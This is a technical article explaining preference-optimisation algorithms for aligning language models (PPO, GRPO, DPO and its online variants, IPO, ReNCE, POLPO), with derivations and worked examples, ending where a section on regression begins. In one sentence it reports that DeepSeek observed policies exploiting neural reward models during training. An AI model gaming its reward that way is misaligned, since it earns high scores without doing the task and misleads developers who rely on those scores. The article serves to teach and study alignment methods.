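# On-policy preference optimisation: alternatives to PPO and GRPO for aligning language models

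## The shared objective, and how PPO and GRPO pursue it

A pretrained language model is good at continuing text, but its answers are not necessarily helpful or correct. Developers therefore train it further, usually in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, it writes its own answers, people or programs score or compare them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better answers more probable. This second stage is on-policy preference optimisation when the answers come from the current version of the model.

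Much of the work in this area uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) began in 2017 as a way to train simulated robots and Atari players, and OpenAI later used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with it. Both algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the log probability of each sampled response in proportion to how much better or worse it scored than a baseline. The alternatives use the same kinds of samples and scores but frame training as a classification, regression or game-playing problem. Most start from the same objective as PPO.

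### Samples and scores

Researchers call the model a policy and write it π(y|x), the probability of giving response y to prompt x. The model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities. It draws each token at random according to those probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different responses. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a single pipeline that serves PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best known of the alternatives. Developers generate candidate responses, judge them, and put the judgements into the form the algorithm needs, whether single scores, pairs or groups.

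For open-ended requests the judge is usually a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives the classic recipe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields a comparison for every pair of responses in it. People disagree about such things. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so it makes sense for a reward model to predict the probability of a preference and not a fixed verdict. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

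$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1.2 gives 77%. To train the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the labelled pairs, where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out a justification for the Bradley–Terry formula from the economics of choice. If a person perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks whichever looks better, and the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly the Bradley–Terry ones.

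The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every response's reward for a prompt changes no preference. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also gives each response a single score, which rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores are rough. When OpenAI trained reward models on data from four fifths of its labellers, the models predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining labellers' choices 69.6% of the time.

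When a program can check the answer, developers often use its score, called a verifiable reward, instead of a reward model. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model puts its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a rule can compare it with the known solution, and a compiler runs its code against test cases. Creative writing still goes to a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses no neural reward model on reasoning tasks, because DeepSeek had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. Its reward gives equal weight to correctness and to following the required format. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published training recipe, reports that adding a reward model's scores to verifiable rewards made results noisier. A checker must also recognise equivalent answers, such as 1/2, 2/4 and 0.5, so Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in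 *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a dedicated mathematics-checking toolkit instead of exact string matching.

### The objective and its optimum

Maximising the score alone would be risky, because a reward model is only reliable on text that resembles its training data. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it:

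$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason for the penalty, which is that it preserves variety in the responses, whereas maximising reward alone would collapse the policy onto a single high-scoring answer.

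This KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix one prompt. The quantity to maximise is the average under π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Writing r as β log exp(r/β) and merging the logarithms turns it into

$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It only fails to sum to one, so divide it by its total, the partition function Z(x), and call the result π*:

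$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity then equals β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy. It reweights the reference policy's probability of each response by the exponential of that response's reward.

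As an example, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.25, and β = 0.5.

| Response | Reward r | exp(r/β) | Optimal probability | β log(π*/π_ref) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| y₂ | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| y₃ | 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| y₄ | −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.80 |

Here Z is 3.30. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.74 and a penalty of 0.14, for a total of 0.60. The unchanged reference policy would score 0.425. A policy that always gave y₁ would get the full reward of 1.0 but a penalty of 0.69, and its total of 0.31 is lower than the reference policy's. With a smaller β, the optimal policy gives y₁ more often, about 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

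Solving the formula for the reward gives an identity on which several of the alternatives rest:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, shown in the last column of the table. Each entry is 0.60 less than the true reward, and this difference is β log Z. The optimal policy and the reference policy therefore determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

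In practice, π* can't be computed directly, because the constant Z(x) sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Llama 3 uses, allows more than two quadrillion responses of just three tokens. The methods differ in how they approximate π* from a handful of samples.

### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the basic policy gradient. It multiplies the gradient of each action's log probability by that action's advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. For a language model the action is the next token. Sampling is expensive, so one would like to take several optimisation steps on each batch, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio ρ_t, the token's probability under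 the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy that sampled it, and clips that ratio:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\Big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

With ε = 0.2, if a token had probability 0.50 when sampled and its advantage is positive, training raises the probability until it reaches 0.60, where the gradient vanishes. If the advantage is negative, training lowers the probability until it reaches 0.40. When the ratio has moved the wrong way, as when a good token has become less likely, the minimum preserves the full gradient, so the clip never blocks a correction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no clip and no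 penalty, the average was −0.39, though it was negative because of a single task, in which a cheetah runs.

The advantages come from a critic, also called a value model, which predicts from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. Write V_t for its prediction just before token t and r_t for the reward at that token. Then δ_t measures how far the outlook improved when the token appeared, and generalised advantage estimation adds up these improvements from token t onwards, giving later ones less weight:

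$$A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

When γ and λ both equal 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the total reward that followed minus the critic's prediction of it. The critic is trained alongside the policy to minimise the squared error of its predictions.

PPO applies the KL penalty through the rewards. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, the last token receives the score for the whole response, and every token's reward includes the term −β(log π_θ − log π_ref). Summed over a response, these rewards give r(x,y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), whose average is the KL-regularised objective. PPO therefore restrains the policy in two separate ways. The clip discourages any one round of updates from moving the policy far from the one that produced the samples, and the penalty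 limits how far the policy moves from the reference over the whole of training. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the expected penalty at each token is never negative, so long responses tend to be penalised more, which could discourage a model from learning to reason at length.

The critic is the most demanding part of PPO. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to estimate the value of unfinished text even though the only real score comes at the end. OpenAI initialised InstructGPT's critic from the reward model's weights. *Tulu 3*'s experiments support that choice, since a critic initialised from a general reward model gave the highest score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. PPO uses four networks when the reward is learned (policy, reference, critic and reward model) and three when it is verifiable.

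### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to get rid of the critic. For each prompt the old policy samples a group of G responses, and the group's own average reward serves as the baseline:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response i receives the same advantage. Suppose a group contains each of the four example responses once. The mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation 0.438, so the advantages are about 1.31, 0.40, −0.29 and −1.43. (This takes the average squared deviation over G responses. Code that divides by G − 1 gets 1.14, 0.35, −0.25 and −1.24, the same pattern on a smaller scale.)

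The third response has a positive reward but a negative advantage, because in GRPO the advantage depends only on how a response's reward compares with the others in its group. The baseline also changes during training. At the start, y₂ is above average, so training makes it more likely, but the average reward rises as y₁ gains probability. Under the optimal policy, the average is 0.74, which is higher than y₂'s reward of 0.6.

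The rest of the objective resembles PPO's, except that the KL penalty leaves the reward and becomes a term of its own:

$$\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G},\qquad L_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\widehat{D}_{i,t}\Big\}$$

$$\widehat{D}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

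The estimate D̂ is never negative for any token. When the tokens are sampled from π_θ, it averages to the true divergence because the ratio π_ref/π_θ averages to one.

DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question from a pool of about 144,000 mathematics questions, set β to 0.04 and made one update after each round of sampling. With a single update, the current and old policies are identical when the gradient is computed, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

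GRPO removes the critic, but it still needs something to score the responses, which can be a neural network or a checker. Descriptions of GRPO sometimes get this wrong. Zeng and colleagues write at one point that it needs no estimated reward model, yet their own pseudocode for it takes a reward model as input, and DeepSeek's original run also used one.

Recipes called GRPO also now differ from the formula. If all responses in a group earn the same reward, the advantage is zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), on models that use tools to solve mathematics problems, adds a small constant to the standard deviation, while *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only prompts with at least one right and one wrong response. Both drop the KL penalty to encourage exploration, so π* no longer describes the target of training. Lanchantin and colleagues keep the penalty but omit the divisions by response length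 and standard deviation, both of which change what GRPO implicitly maximises.

### The offline DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues took another route to the same optimum. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and the unknown term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt. Put the identity for r(x,y) into the Bradley–Terry formula and the partition function cancels:

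$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big),\qquad h(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here h is the implicit reward, and it contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replace π* by the policy in training, π_θ, which turns h into h_θ. Take the negative logarithm, average over labelled pairs, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

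This is the reward model's training loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. It treats each pair as a classification problem. Its gradient raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight that grows as the loser's implicit reward rises relative to the winner's. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate.

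For y₁ and y₄ from the example, training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, y₁ wins 77% of the comparisons, and the average loss is lowest when its implicit reward is 1.2 higher than that of y₄. At that point y₁ is eleven times as likely as y₄, as it is under π*. This pair determines only the ratio, so probabilities of 0.11 and 0.01 would fit as well as 0.56 and 0.05. Determining the whole distribution requires comparisons that link all the responses. The argument also depends on the labels being as noisy as they would be under the Bradley–Terry model. If y₁ won every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grew without limit.

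### Offline, semi-online and online training

In the original DPO procedure, developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy, have people label them, and train on that fixed dataset. Often they skip the sampling and reuse a public dataset that another model generated. The loss is convenient because it works with pairs from any source, but as training proceeds, the pairs become less representative of what the current policy would write.

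Lanchantin and colleagues classify training by s, the number of updates that pass before the model that generates responses receives the latest weights. Offline training never refreshes this model (s = ∞), semi-online training refreshes it every s updates (they tried 5, 10 and 100), and online training refreshes it at every update (s = 1). Only online training is strictly on-policy, meaning that the current policy generates the responses. Real systems can depart from this. PPO usually takes several steps per batch and uses its importance ratio to correct for the mismatch between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. *Tulu 3*'s PPO runs generation and training at the same time on different processors and always trains on the second most recent batch.

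The reference policy can be updated too. Lanchantin and colleagues either froze it or updated it together with the generator, and the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets it to the current policy at the start of each outer round. Updating the reference weakens the restraint on the policy. If the policy in the example reached its optimum, became the new reference and was trained again with the same rewards and β, the new optimum would match the one for β = 0.25 with the original reference. The probability of y₁ would then be 0.79 instead of 0.56.

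To run DPO online, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model or checker scores them, and the scores determine the preference pairs. With a reward model, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. With a mathematics checker, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped any prompt whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. GRPO gets no learning signal from those prompts either, because every response has an advantage of zero.

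Rafailov and colleagues called DPO "RL-free" (free of reinforcement learning). That is a fair description of offline DPO, which doesn't sample from the model during training or use a separate reward model. For online DPO, the term describes only the loss. Training doesn't use a critic, advantage estimates or a clipped ratio, but the model still generates responses throughout, and a reward model or a checker still has to score them.

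## The case for comparing pairs of the model's own responses

Online DPO keeps the loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived but trains on pairs of responses that the policy has just written. Its supporters see it as a much simpler way to get feedback on the model's current behaviour, which is the main attraction of reinforcement learning. Once a pair has been labelled, backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the loss on that pair. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with policy-gradient methods, which have to estimate the gradient of an average over all possible responses and typically train a value model to reduce the noise in that estimate.

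Lanchantin and colleagues, whose online DPO runs did about as well as GRPO, also note that the DPO loss works with pairs from any source, so training can continue on slightly stale samples without an importance ratio. They acknowledge, however, that there is no theoretical guarantee that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

### From iterative DPO to online AI feedback

The method grew out of repeated rounds of offline DPO. In iterative DPO, which Xu and colleagues described in 2023, the policy answers a whole set of prompts, a reward model labels the answers, and the policy trains on them before generating the next set. In early 2024, Yuan and colleagues dropped the separate reward model in their work on self-rewarding language models and had the policy judge its own answers.

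Guo and colleagues shortened each round to a single update. Their policy generates two responses, a larger language model picks the better one, and the policy takes one step on the DPO loss. They preferred a general-purpose language model as the judge because a reward model is trained on a fixed set of old responses and becomes less reliable as the policy's responses diverge from them.

They tested this on Google's PaLM 2, with the smallest version as the policy and a large one as the judge. Human raters comparing summaries of online posts preferred online DPO 64% of the time and offline DPO 8% of the time, and the rest were ties. In a four-way comparison, they chose online DPO 58% of the time and a policy trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback 6% of the time.

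Much of that second margin came from the judge. Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with the reward model from their baseline for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. This version still beat the baseline but won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with the large judge. With a judge no bigger than the policy, online DPO roughly tied with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

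A judge that takes instructions has a practical advantage because developers can change its standard without collecting new labels. Asking the judge to prefer "helpful and very short" answers cut the model's average answer length from about 120 tokens to about 40, but it also cut the raters' average quality score from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the model's score of 3.19 before this training.

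### One training step

To illustrate one step of online DPO, suppose the policy has sampled the four responses from the earlier example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2.

1. A reward model, a checker or an AI judge scores or compares the responses. Guo and colleagues' judge sees each pair in both orders and they average the two results, since language models can favour whichever response comes first.
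2. The training code forms a pair, say y₁ as winner and y₄ as loser.
3. It computes the log probability of both responses under the policy and under the reference policy, which gives the two implicit rewards h_θ and hence the loss.
4. It updates the policy and, in fully online training, copies the new weights to the model that generates responses.

The policy's parameters affect both the loss and which responses are sampled, but the update treats the sampled pair as fixed data. Including the effect on sampling would make pairs with a high loss less likely to appear, which has nothing to do with making the responses better.

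The resulting update follows the negative gradient of the loss:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_l)-h_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Both responses share the weight in front of the bracket. With β = 0.5, this weight falls from 0.25 at the start of training, when the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₄ are equal, to 0.12 at the KL-regularised optimum π*, where they differ by 1.2.

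The reward determines which response wins but does not appear in this expression, so the size of the update depends only on how well the policy already separates the two responses.

### Which pairs to form

With a reward model, Lanchantin and colleagues pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, a rule that is appealing because it is simple and stable. With a mathematics checker, they pair a random correct response with a random incorrect one, but about half the prompts in a batch yielded no pair.

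Both rules leave responses unused. The obvious remedy is to compare every correct response with every incorrect one. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, study several losses of this sort, of which the most direct is the DPO loss averaged over all such pairs. If P is the set of good responses and N the set of bad ones, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all pairs}}=\frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_i)-h_\theta(x,y_j)\big)$$

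The table shows how strongly each rule raises (+) or lowers (−) the log probability of each response in the example. For the all-pairs loss, y₁ and y₂ count as good and y₃ and y₄ as bad.

| Response | Best–worst, at the start | Best–worst, at π* | All pairs, at the start | All pairs, at π* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | +0.25 | +0.12 | +0.125 | +0.070 |
| y₂ | 0 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.092 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.095 |
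| y₄ | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.125 | −0.068 |

By the time the policy reaches π*, the all-pairs loss raises y₂ more than y₁ and lowers y₃ more than y₄. It puts most weight on the responses that the policy separates least well. In this example, GRPO instead gives y₁ and y₄ the advantages that are largest in magnitude.

Leng and colleagues show why using all pairs should help. For a given group, the all-pairs gradient is exactly the average of the gradients that one would get by drawing a pair at random. It therefore points in the same direction on average, without the noise from the draw. (Noise from which responses the policy happened to sample remains.)

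Comparing pairs takes a manageable amount of computation and memory. A group with eight good and eight bad responses contains 64 pairs, and a simple implementation either processes every pair or holds all 16 responses in memory at once. Leng and colleagues instead compute each response's coefficient in a preliminary pass, then backpropagate through the responses one at a time. This gives the same gradient, and memory use hardly grows with group size.

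Training on all pairs instead of random single pairs has produced only a modest measured gain, at least online. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics averaged 43.5% accuracy over six benchmarks with random single pairs and 45.9% with all pairs. The log probability of good responses can fall during training, and adding a term that directly raises it increased these accuracies to 45.7% and 46.6%. The term therefore helped single pairs almost as much as switching to all pairs did, and with the term in place, switching added only 0.9 points. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, also tried both single pairs and all pairs and found them comparable.

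The effects were larger in offline training, but they varied more than Leng and colleagues suggest when they say that groups "consistently" win. Using all pairs raised the overall average of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.5% to 52.0% but lowered that of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from 32.8% to 31.8%. The advantage of using all pairs also shrank when the single pair was the best and worst responses instead of a random pair.

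### Certain labels and the squared loss

A more serious problem is that the DPO loss can push the two responses in a pair too far apart. Under π*, the log-probability gap, log π(y₁) − log π(y₄), is the reward difference divided by β, or 1.2/0.5 = 2.4. But a reward model that ranks the two responses will always pick y₁, and when the label is always the same, the DPO loss keeps widening the gap without limit.

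Fresh sampling weakens the pressure but doesn't reverse it. Once y₄ has become improbable, it seldom appears in a pair, but the response with the lowest reward never wins one, so no comparison makes it more likely. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the same danger in terms of the objective, where DPO's implicit reward has no upper bound and so can overwhelm the KL penalty.

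One solution is to keep the uncertainty in the label. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) use a preference model that outputs the probability p that one response beats the other. They compute the loss with the responses in each order and weight the two losses by p and 1 − p. For DPO, the factor in front of the bracket then becomes β(p − σ(h₁ − h₄)), which is zero when the policy's implied preference matches the label. If p is the Bradley–Terry value of 77%, the factor is zero at a gap of exactly 2.4. Calandriello and colleagues prove more generally that π* is a stationary point of online DPO under the Bradley–Terry model.

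The other solution is to change the loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023 for offline data, replaces the logistic function with a square:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The loss has a target, 1/(2β), and overshooting it costs as much as falling short. Calandriello and colleagues' online IPO applies this loss to pairs from the current policy. They compared it with DPO and with SLiC, a loss that stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed margin. For y₁ and y₄ alone, with β = 0.5, the three losses settle at these gaps:

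| Loss | If y₁ always wins | If y₁ wins 77% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | no limit | 2.4 |
| SLiC | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| IPO | 1.0 | 0.54 |

IPO is bounded, but it doesn't reproduce the KL-regularised optimum. Online, it settles where each response's probability is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\pi\mid x)/\beta\big)$$

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that the response beats a fresh sample from the policy itself. A winning probability takes the place of the reward, and because it lies between 0 and 1, the gap relative to the reference can never exceed 1/β. With Bradley–Terry preferences over all four responses, online IPO gives y₁ a probability of 0.32, compared with 0.56 under π*.

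*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) generalises the loss by letting the compared pair and the opponent come from different distributions. The target for the pair is then the difference between the two responses' chances of beating that opponent, divided by β.

The same β therefore has different effects in different losses. Guo and colleagues settled on 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC. Calandriello and colleagues found that online DPO and IPO behaved very similarly when β was small, but that IPO's results got worse much faster as β increased.

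With β tuned for each method, online IPO performed best in their tests. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise articles, and a PaLM 2 judge preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's 61% of the time and to a plain policy gradient's 79% of the time. The second result is weaker because the policy gradient had neither PPO's clip nor its critic, and the researchers chose the other methods' checkpoints by how well they did against it. The comparison with DPO is fairer, though it covers one task and a very small model.

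### Contrasts with more than one opponent

Zhang and Stratos built ReNCE for mathematical reasoning, as an explicit contrast between the best responses in a group and all the others. Let P be the responses with the group's highest reward, r_max, and N the rest. Each member of P competes against the whole of N in a softmax:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReNCE}}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{y\in P}\log\frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{e^{s(x,y)}+\sum_{y'\in N}e^{s(x,y')}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

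$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\,\big(r_{\max}-r(x,y)\big)$$

With one response on each side and α = 0, the contrastive term is the DPO loss with the sampling policy as its reference. The α term restores some of the reward information by giving worse responses a larger margin for the policy to overcome. In the four-response example, with the paper's α of 0.5, the first update puts 27% of its downward pressure on y₂, 32% on y₃ and 41% on y₄. Without the margin, each would receive a third.

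But the probability of y₂, which has a reward of 0.6, still falls, whereas GRPO would initially raise it. This matters less in mathematics, where Zhang and Stratos give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. Even there, if no response in a group is correct, the wrong answers in the required format become the positive examples.

ReNCE also filters prompts. It samples eight responses to each prompt and trains only on prompts where no more than half of the responses belong to P. It permanently discards a prompt once that share exceeds 80%. The KL penalty is measured from the policy that generated the batch, so it limits how far the policy moves in each round but not over training as a whole. In the ReNCE paper's own comparison, ReNCE had the highest average score, narrowly ahead of a refined version of GRPO.

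*DGPO* (2026) also contrasts sets of responses. It uses a smooth approximation to picking the highest-scoring response in each set. Its loss likewise reduces to a pairwise loss when each set contains a single response.

Responses sometimes have no single ranking to learn from, because a program may have to pass many tests or an answer may have to obey several instructions. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, compare two responses only if one passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 3, and C passes only test 1. Then A beats C, and B cannot be compared with either. A reward equal to the share of tests passed would rank A above B as well as above C.

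Their method, POLPO, treats the implicit rewards as scores in a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings. The model fills a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to e^h among those left. POLPO adds up the probabilities of all rankings τ that agree with the known comparisons and maximises the total:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POLPO}}=-\log\sum_{\tau\ \text{consistent}}\ \prod_{k=1}^{G-1}\frac{e^{h_\theta(x,\tau_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{G}e^{h_\theta(x,\tau_j)}}$$

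Three responses A, B and C have six possible rankings, three of which put A above C. The probabilities of those three sum to σ(h_A − h_C), which doesn't depend on B, so the loss for that comparison is ordinary DPO. With several comparisons, the loss differs from a sum of DPO losses. For example, if one response beats two others and all scores are equal, the joint probability is 1/3, whereas multiplying the probabilities of the two separate comparisons gives 1/4.

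In a controlled experiment with 60 test inputs, a small policy had to assemble a program for a variant of FizzBuzz, which replaces multiples of two given numbers with words. POLPO reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 samples on average. GRPO never reached that level within 512,000 samples when it was rewarded only for complete success, and reached it in seven runs when its reward was the share of tests passed. When the numbers were 3 and 11, GRPO's programs at one point passed 98% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33, a multiple of both.

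On real programming problems the differences are smaller. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with POLPO solved 44.7%, compared with 42.5% for the better version of GRPO and 39.7% for DPO applied to every comparable pair. With a 4-billion-parameter model the figures were 67.9%, 66.6% and 66.3%, close enough that variation between runs could explain much of the gap. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response passes a test that each of the others fails, because no response then beats another.

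### Clipped preference losses

Another proposal borrows PPO's clip. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, multiply each implicit reward by the response's importance ratio ρ, clip the ratio, and put the smaller of the two margins into the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\min\big\{\rho_w h_w-\rho_l h_l,\ \ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_w)\,h_w-\mathrm{clip}(\rho_l)\,h_l\big\}\Big)$$

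They also add a KL penalty towards the reference policy. The method is for repeated passes over a fixed dataset, and they tested it on models of up to about a billion parameters, so their results are little direct evidence about online training.

Liu and colleagues also note that the gap between the implicit rewards can still grow without bound, because clipping limits the change in each round but not the total. Judging by the formula, even the limit within a round seems weaker than PPO's. PPO multiplies the clipped ratio by a fixed advantage, so the gradient vanishes, but here the clipped ratio multiplies h, which depends on the policy, so some gradient remains. Their second algorithm subtracts the batch's average implicit reward from h to limit the growth of the gap.

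### The information that a pair leaves out

The common objection to comparing pairs is that reducing rewards to a winner and a loser discards information. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.99 produce the same label as rewards of 1.0 and −0.2. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to Guo and colleagues' method in *Direct Advantage Regression*, and *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) raises it against the wider family of methods that use language models as judges.

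The objection is weaker when a checker supplies the reward, because a right-or-wrong verdict doesn't measure how much better one response is than another, so there is no such information to lose. The all-pairs loss and ReNCE also address the part about unused responses. With a reward model, soft labels can restore the size of the reward difference. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 0.01 becomes a 50.2% preference and a difference of 1.2 becomes 77%. The objection is strongest against the simplest recipe, in which a reward model scores several responses and the policy is trained only on the fact that the best beat the worst.

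Supporters of pairs can reply that the scores they discard were never very reliable. Guo and colleagues note that people label preferences partly because it is hard to grade how well a response reflects human values. It is doubtful that this carries over to AI judges. In experiments by He and colleagues, AI scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI preferences did. Their method, which uses the scores to weight ordinary supervised fine-tuning, also outperformed online training on AI preferences.

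## The case for fitting rewards by regression

The KL-regularised optimum depends on the size of each reward as well as on how the rewards rank the responses, so supporters of regression argue that training should use the scores and not only their order. At the optimum, a response's implicit reward equals its actual reward up to a constant for each prompt. They therefore treat the actual reward as a target and adjust the policy until the implicit rewards match it up to that constant.

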